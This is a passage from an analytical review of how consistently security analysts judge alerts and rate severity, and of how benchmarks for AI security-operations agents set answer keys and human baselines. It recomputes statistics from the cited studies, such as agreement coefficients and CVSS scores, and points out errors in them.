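The first step is the observed disagreement. When an alert has only two possible verdicts, and *a* analysts choose one while *b* choose the other, the alert contributes 2ab / (a + b − 1) to the total:

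- Cases 1 and 2 contribute nothing, because the verdicts are unanimous.
- Cases 3 and 4 each split 9–3 and contribute 2 × 9 × 3 / 11 = 4.91.
- Case 5 splits 9–2 and contributes 2 × 9 × 2 / 10 = 3.60.
- Case 6 splits 10–1 and contributes 2 × 10 × 1 / 10 = 2.00.

These add up to 15.42, and dividing by the 69 verdicts gives

Dₒ = 15.42 / 69 ≈ 0.2235

The disagreement expected by chance depends only on the totals:

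Dₑ = 2 × 24 × 45 / (69 × 68) ≈ 0.4604

α = 1 − 0.2235 / 0.4604 ≈ 0.51

Two analysts picked at random would give the same verdict on about 78% of the cases, and the group disagreed roughly half as often as chance would predict. Of the answers given, 87% were correct. If each analyst were right 87% of the time and their errors were independent, two analysts would agree on 77% of the cases, which is close to the observed rate.

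If blanks are counted as a third category, "no answer", alpha falls to 0.42. Leaving them out seems more reasonable here, since a blank more likely means that an analyst ran out of time than that they judged the case undecidable. But the skipped cases may be the ones on which an analyst would have disagreed with the others.

Having only six cases is a bigger problem. Without Case 6, alpha would be 0.38, and without Case 4 it would be 0.61. Leaving out each case in turn gives a rough standard error of 0.18, so the data are compatible with anything from poor to very good agreement. That calculation also treats the cases as a random sample of the SOC's alerts, but the researchers picked them by hand to vary in difficulty. The same 12 people could have agreed on every case if all six had been easy scans.

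Case 4 also has a disputed answer, since Moosmann and colleagues count it as a false alarm but call it a true alarm in a footnote. If the footnote is right, the results can be read in two ways.

According to the main text, nine analysts recognised that the traffic was harmless. If it was actually malicious, those nine were wrong and the other three were right, so the number of correct decisions would drop from 60 to 54, or 75%. Alpha would stay at 0.51 because it depends only on the analysts' verdicts, which don't change. The two explanations marked correct would no longer count, since the researchers never accepted an explanation for a wrong verdict.

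The researchers may instead have used the footnote's answer when they marked the case, although the main text makes this less likely. Nine analysts would then have said "true", the totals would be 30 "true" and 39 "false", chance disagreement would rise to 0.4987, and alpha would be about 0.55. The difference in alpha is small compared with the uncertainty from having only six cases, but one doubtful reference label can move the human accuracy score by eight percentage points.

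### Junior analysts in Eindhoven

The 2023 experiment by Kersten and colleagues used many more alerts. Ten tier-one interns each judged 80 alerts from a pool of 200, so that four interns judged each alert. Five had trained in the 13-step process and followed it, while the other five investigated in their own way.

On the 50 alerts with reference labels, the interns gave 174 correct verdicts out of 200, or 87%. Individual scores ranged from 70% to 95%. Those who followed the process were right 92% of the time and the others 82%. Both groups scored 95% on harmless alerts, so the whole difference came from the planted attacks, where those who followed the process scored 89% and the others 66%.

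The totals for each analyst don't include which alerts they got wrong, so agreement between two analysts can only be estimated. If errors were independent, two interns without the process would agree on about 55% of the attack alerts, close to the 50% expected if both guessed at random. Two interns with the process would agree on about 80%. Real agreement may be higher, because some attacks are harder to recognise than others and both interns would be more likely to get those wrong.

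The study by Kersten and colleagues leaves some doubt about the effect of the process. The first five interns hired got the extra training and the next five did not, so the groups were not random. A tier-two analyst at the SOC also helped design the process and set the reference labels, so interns who followed it might just have learned to think like the person marking them. This second problem matters less because the gain came from planted attacks, whose labels don't depend on anyone's opinion.

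*A Security Alert Investigation Tool Supporting Tier 1 Analysts* (Kersten, Darré and colleagues, 2025) reports a later experiment at the same SOC, with verdicts for each alert. The experiment tested software that leads analysts through the same process. Four interns, all hired about two months earlier, each judged ten alerts while thinking aloud. There were 20 alerts in total, and only two interns judged each one. Moosmann and colleagues incorrectly describe the experiment as ten alerts seen by four analysts.

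The four interns made one mistake each, so 36 of their 40 verdicts were correct. Each mistake was on a different alert, so the pairs disagreed on four of the 20 alerts and agreed on the other 16 (80%). With 18 "interesting" verdicts and 22 "not interesting", alpha is about 0.61. That is slightly higher than the 0.51 for Moosmann and colleagues' cases, but both studies had too few alerts for the difference to be meaningful.

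The median investigation took 10 minutes. Harmless alerts took 7 minutes and attacks took 16.5. The slowest investigation took 44 minutes. Thinking aloud slows people down, so these times are probably longer than in normal work.

Kersten and colleagues attribute all but one of the four mistakes to differences between the experiment and the interns' normal work. Their descriptions of the mistakes support this only in part:

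- One intern dismissed an attack because the attacker's control server was no longer active. It may well have been active when the traffic was first recorded, so this was an effect of replaying an old attack.
- Another dismissed malware that was contacting its control server, on the grounds that it was only checking for a response. The researchers themselves call this an error of judgement.
- A third correctly worked out that a scan was malicious but had failed, and labelled it "interesting", although this SOC does not escalate failed attacks.
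- The fourth missed later activity because the new software searched only 30 minutes either side of the alert by default.

Only the first of these clearly depends on the experimental setting, because analysts in any SOC can misread evidence, apply a category differently or search too short a period. In the third case, the intern's answer differed from the reference label only in the category chosen, not in the account of what had happened.

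The replayed attacks have another drawback for using these scores as a human baseline. The recordings came from a public website about malware traffic, so a language model's training data may include descriptions of them, while the interns had to work out the attacks for themselves.

Kersten and colleagues also gave three of the alerts to cybersecurity students who had just received the SOC's basic training in alert analysis, and analysed the answers of 54 of them. The students were right 81% of the time on a failed scan and 76% on a real attack. On a harmless alert with many successful connections, 26 called it harmless and 28 called it interesting. Across the three alerts, two students would agree about 60% of the time, and alpha is 0.21. The interns, who had a couple of months' more practice, gave five correct verdicts out of six on the same alerts and usually took much less time. Three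 alerts are too few for a precise comparison, but the results suggest that students are a poor substitute even for very junior analysts.

### How the investigations differed

In *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert...* (2025), Kersten, Beelen and colleagues studied how interns reach a verdict. Five interns thought aloud while investigating 200 alerts, with two interns separately assigned to each alert, for a total of 400 investigations. The researchers coded what information each intern gathered and in what order. They did not report whether the verdicts were correct or whether the two interns on each alert agreed. The alerts have the same breakdown by type as those in the 2023 experiment, and a second part of the study closely resembles the test of the software. The three papers therefore probably share material and should not count as three independent confirmations.

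The interns had similar education, the same training and about three months' experience, yet they worked in different ways. Some began by reading the rule that had fired and moved steadily through the evidence, while others jumped back and forth. In one investigation, an intern went through the same cycle eight times: open a log, look up an address, realise it was the wrong log, and search for another.

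The analysts looked at context, such as connection logs, in 97% of investigations, but considered related or earlier alerts in only 48% and information about the rule itself in 53%. Only one intern searched for how often an alert had fired before. The others relied on memory, which may help explain why two people in the same SOC can have different impressions of which alerts are usually false.

Interns also stopped early when they found something that seemed decisive. In 24 investigations of harmless alerts, they gave as a direct reason for dismissing the alert a "404" response, which means the requested page did not exist. This is often sensible and saves time. Across all investigations, the median number of recorded actions was four for harmless alerts and eight for attacks.

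In the second part of the study, four other interns used the software, which displayed the steps and prepared some of the searches. They considered the rule in every investigation and related alerts in 89% of them. They needed fewer actions on attack alerts, with a median of 5.5. If analysts disagree partly because they look at different evidence, such software should reduce disagreement, but the study did not measure this.

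### Finding attacks in a stream of alerts

In the experiments described so far, the researchers told participants which alerts to judge. Analysts in a SOC also have to decide which alerts deserve attention. *SAIBERSOC* (Rosso, Campobasso and colleagues, 2020) tested this decision with 124 master's students in 63 groups, acting as tier-one analysts. Only 14 of the students specialised in security.

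The groups had 50 minutes to watch alerts from recorded university traffic, into which the researchers had inserted two attacks. One imitated Mirai, malware that takes over devices by guessing their passwords, and raised many high-priority alerts. The other exploited a flaw in the Exim mail server and raised just one. Each group could report up to five incidents. To get credit for an attack, a group had to give the exact addresses of the attacker and the victim, so a typing error counted as a miss.

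Of the 63 groups, 22 reported the Mirai attack and 26 reported the Exim attack. The groups submitted 162 reports, and more than two thirds described something other than the planted attacks. The students knew there was at least one attack and earned extra credit for finding one, which probably encouraged them to report too much.

Groups that found an attack often did not fully understand it. Of the 22 groups that reported Mirai, only ten identified weak credentials as the attacker's way in. For Exim, 22 of 26 correctly identified how the attacker got in, but only five noticed the scan that came first. The gap resembles the one between verdicts and explanations in the exercise by Moosmann and colleagues, although the participants here were novices who chose from a list of answers.

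Rosso and colleagues mainly wanted to test whether their method could detect a small change to a SOC's setup. About half the groups saw alerts from the default set of rules. For the rest, the researchers switched off 2,753 rules (14% of the active total) that covered matters such as chat software and were unrelated to either attack. The share of groups that found the Exim attack was 55% with the reduced set, compared with 28% with the default set. Among groups that found an attack, the change made no clear difference to how well they investigated it.

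The students had the same training, time and attacks, but their success rate on one attack nearly doubled when fewer irrelevant alerts surrounded it. A human score from such a test therefore depends on the alert queue as well as the people. An AI agent given only the two attack alerts has an easier task than these students had.

*Studying analysts’ data triage operations in cyber defense situational analysis* (Zhong, Yen and colleagues, 2017) examined how professional analysts from the US Army Research Laboratory sort through large amounts of monitoring data. Moosmann and colleagues report 30 participants and note that the data came from a simulation run years earlier, so the analysts were not working on their own network. An earlier related paper, *Automate cybersecurity data triage by leveraging human analysts* (2016), mentions 29 analysts who worked through the same intrusion alerts and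 firewall logs.

To automate triage, the researchers recorded the analysts' operations, such as searching and filtering, and turned them into rules. The false positive and false negative rates in the 2016 paper measure how well the automatic system performed. They do not show how accurate the analysts were or how often they agreed, so neither rate can serve as a human baseline. With 30 professionals and shared data, the study could have been a good test of agreement.

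### Colleagues, stakes and the alert mix

Giving every analyst the same alerts, the same access to log sources, and the same list of categories removes several ordinary causes of disagreement. The remaining disagreement must come mostly from mistakes and from differences in how analysts search, what they already know, and how much doubt they tolerate. This makes the design useful for studying individuals, but it also takes away things that analysts rely on.

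Most obviously, the exercise did not allow participants to ask a colleague. In the questionnaire by Moosmann and colleagues, 92% of them said they do this when they are unsure about an alarm. A short conversation might have settled the 9–3 splits, but not necessarily correctly, since a confident colleague can spread a mistake as easily as fix one. If the footnote about Case 4 is right, most of the people an analyst could have asked about that case were wrong.

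The participants also had to choose between "true" and "false", even though a third of them said that when unsure they would open a ticket and pass the case on. In the Eindhoven experiments, "interesting" meant that the alert should go to a more senior analyst, so an unsure intern could safely choose it. Calling a harmless alert "interesting" therefore takes up some of a senior colleague's time, whereas calling one "true" in the other exercise is a wrong statement about what happened.

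Moosmann and colleagues offered the analysts in both SOCs no reward for doing well and told them that nobody would use the exercise to evaluate them. This is good research ethics, but it is hard to know which way it biases the results. Some people may take less care when no customer will suffer from a missed attack, while others may judge more honestly because they don't fear blame.

The mix of alerts affects measured accuracy, and the size of this effect can be estimated. In the 2023 experiment by Kersten and colleagues, planted attacks caused 22 of the 200 alerts that the interns saw, but all 22 were among the 50 that counted towards the score. If the scored alerts had included attacks in the same proportion as the full set, accuracy would have been about 91% without the process and 94% with it, instead of 82% and 92%. The benefit of the process would have shrunk from ten points to two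 or three because attacks would have made up less of the total, even though the interns would have been no better at recognising them.

Even 11% is far more than most SOCs encounter. The interns wrongly escalated about 5% of harmless alerts, a rate based on only six errors. At that rate, analysts handling the nearly 14,000 alerts a day that remained after automatic blocking at the Illinois supercomputing center would send about 750 harmless alerts a day to senior colleagues. A team of nine could not investigate that many, so its members must dismiss alerts more readily than the interns did or leave many unread.

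## Repeat-rating studies of severity and forensic findings

Very few researchers have measured whether analysts agree on how serious an incident is. The nearest direct evidence comes from *Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale* (Freitas, Gharib and Magenheim, 2026), a Microsoft paper describing software that ranks the incidents in a SOC's queue. To test it, security experts chose the incidents that deserved attention first from the queues of 1,000 organisations, without seeing the software's ranking. Sorting the same queues by severity label put only 52% of the experts' top ten in the first ten places, while random order would have put about 10% there.

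Detection rules had set those labels, so the gap doesn't show whether analysts agree with each other. Freitas and colleagues say that the experts who ranked a public set of 499 queues settled disagreements by adjudication, but they published only the final rankings, so readers can't tell how often the experts initially agreed.

The best evidence therefore comes from related judgements, mainly about software vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could exploit.

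### How consistently people score vulnerabilities

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is the standard way to rate how severe a vulnerability is. Scores run from 0 to 10 and fall into bands: low (up to 3.9), medium (4.0 to 6.9), high (7.0 to 8.9) and critical (9.0 and above). In version 3.1, raters pick a value for each of eight components, and a formula calculates the score from those values.

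Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2024), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, surveyed 196 people who had used CVSS for 6.5 years on average. Each scored four of eight vulnerabilities from written descriptions. The researchers concentrated on three components that experienced users had described as troublesome:

- Attack Vector: from where can an attacker reach the flaw?
- User Interaction: does a victim have to do something for the attack to work?
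- Scope: does the damage extend beyond the part of the system that the flawed component's own security controls cover?

The last column of this table follows from the published splits.

| Component | Vulnerability | Raters' answers | Chance that two raters match |
|---|---|---|---|
| User Interaction | Reflected cross-site scripting | 76% required, 24% none | 64% |
| User Interaction | Stored cross-site scripting | 58% required, 42% none | 51% |
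| Attack Vector | Google Chrome flaw | About 70% network, 30% local | 58% |
| Attack Vector | Adobe Acrobat flaw | About 60% local, 40% network | 52% |
| Scope | Each of five vulnerabilities | About 60% unchanged, 40% changed | 52% |

When raters split between two values, the chance that two ratings match can't fall much below 50%, so several of these results are close to the lowest possible agreement.

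Cross-site scripting lets an attacker run code in the browser of someone visiting a website. In the reflected kind, the victim has to click a crafted link, while in the stored kind, the code is saved on the page and runs for every visitor. In the official CVSS examples, merely visiting a page counts as user interaction, but 42% of the raters said it does not.

For Scope, about 60% of raters chose "unchanged" for every vulnerability, including the two for which the official examples imply "changed". The answers hardly depended on which vulnerability was being rated, and a majority vote would have given the wrong value for those two. One participant compared asking ten people about Scope to "10 coin tosses". CVSS 4.0, published in 2023, dropped Scope.

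Wunder and colleagues chose CVSS components that they expected people to rate inconsistently, so these figures probably overstate disagreement across CVSS as a whole. But the vulnerability types they used are among the most common, and an older study by Holm and Afridi, which used CVSS version 2 and mostly randomly chosen vulnerabilities, also found a lot of inconsistency. There, 38% of ratings differed in severity from those in the US National Vulnerability Database.

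### How one component changes the band

Take a cross-site scripting flaw that anyone can exploit easily over the network without an account, and that does limited damage to confidentiality and integrity. If Scope is "changed", the version 3.1 formula is

score = 1.08 × (impact + exploitability), rounded up to one decimal place

Impact comes to 2.727 for this flaw. Exploitability is a product of numbers for the components that describe the attack, and the last factor is 0.62 if the attack requires user interaction and 0.85 if it doesn't:

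- Required: 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 2.835, so the score is 1.08 × 5.562 = 6.007, which rounds up to 6.1 (medium).
- None: 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887, so the score is 1.08 × 6.614 = 7.143, which rounds up to 7.2 (high).

Two raters who agree on the other seven components put the flaw in different severity bands if they disagree about whether visiting a page counts as user interaction. But if Scope is "unchanged", the scores are 5.4 and 6.5, both medium.

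If raters split on these two components as they did for stored cross-site scripting, made the two choices independently, and agreed on everything else, about 17% would rate the flaw high and the rest medium. Two raters would then choose different bands 28% of the time. If an organisation promises to patch high-severity flaws within a week and medium ones within a month, quite a few of its deadlines would depend on who scored the flaw.

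### The same raters nine months later

Nine months after the survey, 59 of the participants scored two of their original vulnerabilities again, mixed with two they had not seen. Wunder and colleagues report that 68% gave a different severity. That figure is easy to misread, because it apparently counts everyone who changed at least one of their two ratings. Per rating, the result is milder:

| Vulnerability | Same severity | Lower | Higher | Share changed |
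|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored cross-site scripting | 19 | 5 | 8 | 41% |
| Web server that reveals its version | 21 | 5 | 6 | 34% |
| Adobe Acrobat flaw | 15 | 6 | 6 | 44% |
| Missing protection on browser cookies | 12 | 8 | 7 | 56% |

Of the 118 ratings, 51 (43%) changed. Of these, 24 went down and 27 went up, so the raters had not collectively become stricter or more lenient. The changes also don't seem to come from a few erratic people. About 68% of participants changed at least one of their two ratings, which is the share expected if each rating changed independently at the rates in the table.

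These were hard cases, because Wunder and colleagues deliberately chose the less consistently rated of two similar vulnerabilities for each group. The server version and cookie protection weaknesses can't do damage by themselves, and some participants thought CVSS shouldn't apply to them at all. A rating can also change band when its score moves only slightly across a boundary. Even so, someone who changes their own ratings this often will also disagree with a colleague who shares all their views, so a good part of the disagreement between raters may come from each rater's own inconsistency.

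No comparable test seems to exist for SOC incidents. Such a test would have to keep the evidence fixed, since analysts often have good reason to revise a live incident's severity as they learn more.

### Weighted kappa

The table of repeat ratings treats a move from medium to high the same as a move from low to critical. So does ordinary kappa. Weighted kappa gives each pair of ratings a penalty that grows with the distance between them:

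weighted κ = 1 − (average observed penalty) / (average penalty expected by chance)

With linear weights, the penalty is proportional to the number of steps between the ratings, and with quadratic weights it is proportional to the square of that number. Suppose two pairs of analysts each rate 100 incidents, and every analyst rates 40 low, 30 medium, 20 high and 10 critical. The pairs differ only in how far apart their ratings are when they disagree.

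| Steps apart | Example | Linear penalty | Quadratic penalty | First pair | Second pair | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | High and high | 0 | 0 | 64 | 64 | 30 |
| 1 | High and critical | 1/3 | 1/9 | 36 | 28 | 40 |
| 2 | Medium and critical | 2/3 | 4/9 | 0 | 0 | 22 |
| 3 | Low and critical | 1 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

Both pairs agree on 64 incidents, so each has an ordinary kappa of (0.64 − 0.30) / 0.70 = 0.49. With quadratic weights, the total penalty expected by chance is 40/9 + 22 × 4/9 + 8 = 22.2. The first pair's penalty is 36/9 = 4, which gives a weighted kappa of 0.82. The second pair's penalty is 28/9 + 8 = 11.1, which gives 0.50. Linear weights give 0.67 for the first pair and 0.52 for the second.

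The choice of weights for kappa can change how much agreement a study reports. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors rated the strength of security controls on a scale from 0 to 3. They agreed exactly on 60% of 30 ratings and were within one step on all but one. Weighted kappa was 0.58 with linear weights, which counts as "moderate" agreement, and 0.73 with quadratic weights, which counts as "substantial" agreement.

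Both schemes also assume that every step matters equally. In a SOC that wakes someone at night only for high and critical incidents, confusing medium with high does more harm than confusing low with medium. Such a SOC could set its own penalties, preferably before seeing the ratings.

### When severity depends on the organisation

The CVSS results apply only partly to incidents. The CVSS base score, which Wunder and colleagues studied, is meant to describe a flaw the same way wherever the software runs. Incident severity also depends on which machine is involved and what the organisation uses it for. A SOC practitioner quoted in *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (2026) said that "the priority and meaning of the alert can change completely" with the asset's role.

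Wunder and colleagues chose their three components partly because these depend little on context. Participants commented on missing context three to nine times for each of them, but 67 times for the components that describe damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. Judging damage is central to rating an incident, so analysts could disagree about incidents more than the CVSS figures suggest. They could also disagree less, because they can look up their own organisation's machines, which the survey participants could not, and colleagues in one SOC may share habits that the 196 participants didn't. The CVSS percentages therefore shouldn't be used as estimates of disagreement about incidents.

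In *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response*, Spring, Hatleback and colleagues (2019) proposed Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which replaces the numerical score with a decision tree. The analyst answers a few questions, some about the organisation, and arrives at one of four levels of urgency, from deferring the fix to acting immediately.

*Evaluation of the Draft Trees* reports a pilot by SSVC's developers at the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which helps software suppliers and researchers handle vulnerabilities. Six analysts assessed nine vulnerabilities, once for the software's supplier and once for an organisation using it. All six received the same information sheet, including a description of the organisation, so differences in how they search for evidence could not affect the results.

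| Question | Possible answers | Fleiss' kappa | Largest gap between analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is anyone exploiting the flaw? | 3 | 0.81 | 1 step |
| How much control does an attacker gain? | 2 | 0.68 | 1 step |
| How exposed is the system? | 3 | 0.48 | 1 step |
| How badly would the organisation's mission suffer? | 5 | 0.15 | 2 steps |
| How badly could people be harmed? | 5 | 0.12 | 2 steps |
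| Resulting urgency for the supplier | 4 | 0.23 | 1 step |
| Resulting urgency for the user | 4 | 0.30 | 2 steps |

Analysts agreed well on technical facts but poorly on consequences. The number of possible answers affects kappa, so the rows aren't strictly comparable, but that can't fully explain the difference. A question with only two answers, about how valuable the product was to its supplier, had a kappa of just 0.26, and the developers removed it. Ordinary kappa also makes the supplier result look worse than it was, since no two analysts were more than one step apart.

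Five of the six analysts had written SSVC, and the group met to discuss its differences before calculating the figures. Both facts should have raised agreement. The estimates are rough because they cover only nine vulnerabilities, but they suggest that people can have all the same facts about a case and still disagree on how much it matters to the organisation. A SOC analyst makes a similar judgement when deciding whether a compromised server is a medium or a critical incident.

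### Forensic examiners and background information

Severity also depends on how far an intrusion reached, and analysts can't rate what they haven't found. Digital forensic examiners, who search computers and storage for evidence, do work that resembles a long tier-two investigation. In *A hierarchy of expert performance (HEP) applied to digital forensics*, Sunde and Dror (2021) tested whether these examiners find the same evidence and whether background information changes what they find.

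In one study, 53 examiners from eight countries received the same evidence file from a case about leaked confidential information. The file contained the emails, chats, documents and browsing history from a work computer. A control group received only this scenario. A second group also learned that the suspect had confessed, and a third learned that the suspect had sided with the workers in a wage dispute, which hinted at a motive. A fourth group received information that pointed to innocence.

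Sunde and Dror counted how many of 11 selected traces each examiner noticed. None of the traces was complex, yet nobody found all 11. According to Forensic Magazine's *Study Suggests Digital Forensic Experts are Prone to Bias*, two thirds of the examiners found between five and eight, and about a quarter found four or fewer. The group with the hint of a motive found the most traces, and the group that expected innocence found the fewest. The group told of a confession found about as many as the control group. Perhaps a confession makes further searching seem unnecessary, though the results can't confirm that.

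Examiners given identical background information also differed a great deal. The highest reliability coefficients for their observations were 0.51, in the group told of the confession, and 0.44, in the group that expected innocence. Values below 0.667 are conventionally considered inadequate for this coefficient. Bastian, in *New Study Reveals Digital Forensic Examiners Inclined to Biasability*, also reports low consistency in the examiners' interpretations and conclusions. Much of the disagreement would therefore have remained even without the background information.

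All 11 traces were in the file, so by this count the examiners who suspected guilt did the more complete job. The comparable risk in a SOC is that an analyst stops searching too soon after reading "probably the vulnerability scanner again" in a colleague's note. This seems plausible because the Eindhoven interns often stopped at the first decisive clue, but Sunde and Dror did not test SOC analysts.

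Their proposed remedy, giving examiners only information relevant to the task, is harder to apply in a SOC. A confession is clearly not evidence of what is on a disk, but knowing that the last 50 alerts from a rule were harmless is both a source of bias and real evidence about the next one. Withholding that history would make analysts more independent but probably less accurate.

### Structured criteria and training

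People might agree more if they had clear criteria and learned to use them. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a payment protocol for AI agents, reports the most encouraging figures. Eight raters practised on two examples, then rated threats using CVSS version 4.0 and a ten-item scale for risks specific to AI agents. Pairs of raters put a threat in the same severity band 92% of the time, and the raters' bands matched the original rater's in 111 of 120 cases.

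Part of that agreement comes from how the final score is calculated, which is roughly by averaging the CVSS score and the total for the ten items. A one-point difference in CVSS changes the final score by only half a point, so raters can disagree on components and still assign the same band. The paper reports agreement only on the bands. Its main statistic, 0.98 on a weighted relative of AC1, tends to run high when one category dominates, as AC1 does. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.80, with a confidence interval from 0.52 to 0.98.

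Training raters has had mixed results. In *An Empirical Study on Using Large Language Models* (2023), pairs of raters, nearly all of them students, classified reports of attacks on software supply chains. They trained until they agreed consistently, but their kappa was only 0.34 when they later judged the attacks' impacts. In the CVSS survey by Wunder and colleagues, official training courses had no detectable effect, but only about a dozen of the 196 participants had taken each course, so the survey could easily have missed a useful effect.

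The effect of experience on accuracy is also unclear. *The Effect of Security Education and Expertise on Security Assessments* (Allodi, Cremonini and colleagues, 2018) compared the accuracy of CVSS raters with different backgrounds. Wunder and colleagues report that later work by Allodi's group found that accuracy rose with years of experience, but it did not in their own survey. One possible reason for the difference is that Allodi's group left out the Scope metric, which even long-time users say they don't understand.

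Reading the CVSS documentation seems to help. Survey participants who consulted it while scoring did better by about 0.4 standard deviations, and those who correctly answered questions about its finer points also did better. Careful people may be more likely to read documentation, so this doesn't prove that handing it out would help. About 30% of participants had never opened it.

A written rule that visiting a page counts as user interaction would settle the stored cross-site scripting question for anyone who read it. A SOC can write similar rules for incident severity, for example that any confirmed intrusion on a payroll server is critical. Its analysts would then agree almost every time they recognised such an intrusion, because whoever wrote the rule had already judged how much the payroll server matters.

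## Answer keys and human scores in agent benchmarks

A benchmark for AI agents needs a reference label for every case. Researchers can stage an attack, so that they know which activity was malicious, or ask experts to judge what happened. Labels from staged attacks don't depend on anyone's opinion, but they cover only what the researchers thought to stage. Experts can label real material, though they sometimes disagree with each other and make mistakes.

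Neither method produces a human score. The people who write an answer key may have plenty of time and may know how the case was built. Measuring how well analysts do on a benchmark requires giving them the same cases without the answers, and benchmark authors can easily skip that extra work.

### Labels from staged attacks

In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) built the ALERT-BENCH benchmark from recorded network activity that includes a multi-stage attack. They replayed four days of logs through Wazuh, an open-source monitoring product, to generate alerts. An agent receives one alert, searches the logs for whatever else it needs, and decides whether to escalate or dismiss it. The recording came with notes identifying the attack events. An alert that matches one of those events counts as attack-related, and every other alert counts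 as benign. Of the sample's 1,247 alerts, 225 are attack-related.

This rule doesn't allow an "undetermined" verdict, even where the evidence is ambiguous. For three of the 225 attack alerts, the same log line appears elsewhere in the recording with the opposite label, differing only in its time and process number. Nobody could tell the two versions apart using only the line. The best agent tested missed seven attack alerts, including these three.

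The labels also identify who caused an event, but not what an analyst should do about it. Of the attack alerts, 220 came from an intruder guessing page addresses on a web server or scanning for weaknesses in WordPress, a website publishing system. Yang and colleagues would probably have classified most of these as attack attempts, and the Eindhoven SOC does not escalate failed attacks. An analyst who followed that policy could get a low score for dismissing many of the alerts. Escalating them was still the better choice in hindsight, because the campaign also included an attempt to gain administrator rights.

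Researchers who stage attacks still need a source for severity ratings. Rieger, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Possibilities and limitations of using large language models (LLMs) for alert classification*, collected 178 alerts in a small laboratory network. They knew which alerts were true because they had carried out the attacks. For severity, they used the level that Wazuh's rules assigned, partly to avoid the "subjective variability" of human ratings.

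As a result of that choice, the answer key rates 136 of the 178 alerts as low. Only 74 are false alarms, so "low" is the correct answer for at least 62 of the 104 alerts from staged attacks. A language model that rates one of these as high loses a mark, although many analysts might give the same rating. Rieger and colleagues found that models prioritised alerts poorly and rated too many as severe. The key may explain part of that result, especially since severity labels from detection rules also matched experts' priorities poorly in the Microsoft study.

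### How engineers labelled SIR-Bench

*SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of the same name, built at Amazon Web Services, that combines staged attacks with expert judgement. The team took 129 patterns from past security incidents and replayed them in cloud accounts set up for the purpose. A language model helped produce variations, bringing the total to 794 cases, of which 475 were attacks and 319 were false alarms. Software then matched the actions it had carried out to the resulting log entries and listed the findings that a good investigation should uncover. Security engineers added findings that require inference and removed any that the logs could not reasonably support.

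Each case was labelled by one of five engineers with three to eight years of experience in incident response and reviewed by another, and they discussed the roughly 8% of cases on which they disagreed. They agreed on whether a case was an attack 94.2% of the time, with a kappa of 0.87. Their lists of the findings that an agent has to discover beyond the alert itself overlapped by 81.3% on average, measured as the number of findings on both lists divided by the number on at least one. For example, two engineers who each list ten findings and have nine in common get 9/11, or 82%.

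Reviewing a label is weaker evidence than labelling independently, because the reviewer sees the first answer and only has to decide whether to object. Suppose the first engineer gets 10 of 100 cases wrong. If an equally accurate colleague labelled the same cases blind and made independent errors, the two would disagree on 18. A reviewer who saw the first labels, noticed half the mistakes and accepted everything else would disagree on only 5. Agreement would be 95% instead of 82%, but five wrong labels would remain in the key.

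Begimher and colleagues don't describe a blind second labelling, so it is hard to know how much of the 94.2% reflects independent judgement. They also report the same two figures, 94.2% and 0.87, for a separate exercise in which members of their security team marked whether agents' reports contained the expected findings. Two exercises are unlikely to give identical results, so the figures may belong to only one of them.

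The choice of cases also raises agreement. False alarms had to look suspicious enough to trigger an alert "while being definitively benign upon investigation". Examples include routine administration that resembles an attack and storage that its owner deliberately made public. The engineers rejected about 15% of the generated variations because the sequence of events was unrealistic or left too little evidence. When a source incident had been a false alarm, the team turned it into an attack by running malicious actions in the same environment.

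These steps are sensible for a benchmark, since a case with no clear answer is hard to score. But they remove the cases analysts are most likely to disagree on, such as the unexplained alerts that made up almost a quarter of all alerts at the Illinois supercomputing center. If engineers agreed on 94.2% of clear cases but only half of ambiguous ones, and a fifth of all cases were ambiguous, their overall agreement would be about 85%.

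The overlap between findings has a similar weakness. The engineers worked from a list that software had drafted, so they probably agreed more than two people who had each started without one.

### Where the tier-two figures come from

Begimher and colleagues report that their own agent detected 97.1% of the attacks and correctly rejected 73.4% of the false alarms, averaged over ten runs. They say tier-two analysts detect about 85–90% of attacks and reject 70–80% of false alarms. On these figures, the agent is better than the analysts at detection and about as good at rejection.

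The paper cites only "SOC operational data" as the source of its human figures. It doesn't say how many analysts or cases the data covers, how anyone decided which verdicts were right, or whether the alerts resembled those in the benchmark. It doesn't report giving any of the 794 cases to analysts. It introduces its results on investigation depth as a comparison with human baselines, but those results cover only the agent.

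A detection rate is especially hard to get from live data. It is the number of attacks caught divided by the number that occurred, and a SOC's records don't reliably contain the second number. When an analyst mistakes an attack for harmless activity, the ticket looks like any other closed ticket unless someone discovers the attack later. Suppose analysts catch 90 attacks and the SOC later learns of ten that they dismissed. Their apparent detection rate is 90%. If they also dismissed 30 that nobody discovered, the true rate is 90/130, or 69%.

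Planted attacks or a thorough recheck of closed alerts would help, but Begimher and colleagues don't mention either. The rejection rate is easier to estimate because further investigation usually shows when an analyst has wrongly escalated a harmless alert.

Even accurate figures would describe a different task from the benchmark's. Tier-two analysts mostly see alerts that tier one has escalated, which are probably harder than average. Begimher and colleagues say these analysts work under time pressure with incomplete information, whereas engineers had checked that the benchmark's logs contained enough evidence.

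The agent's rejection rate is also uncertain. The paper breaks it down by type of attack, and the breakdown doesn't add up to the headline figure:

| Type of case | False alarms | Share rejected | Number rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 59 | 61.0% | 36 |
| Unauthorised access | 112 | 76.8% | 86 |
| Misconfiguration | 75 | 82.7% | 62 |
| Malicious file execution | 73 | 47.8% | 35 |
| All types | 319 | 68.6% | 219 |

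The reported 73.4% would require 234 rejections. That figure puts the agent inside the range for human analysts, while 68.6% would put it just below. The same calculation for attacks gives the reported 97.1%, so the discrepancy affects only the false alarms.

The results on investigation depth contain a clearer error. The agent reportedly made at least five new findings in 68.4% of attack cases, but this overall share can't exceed the highest share for any attack type, which is 61.2%. Weighting the four types by number of cases gives 45%.

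### Recomputing the F3 score

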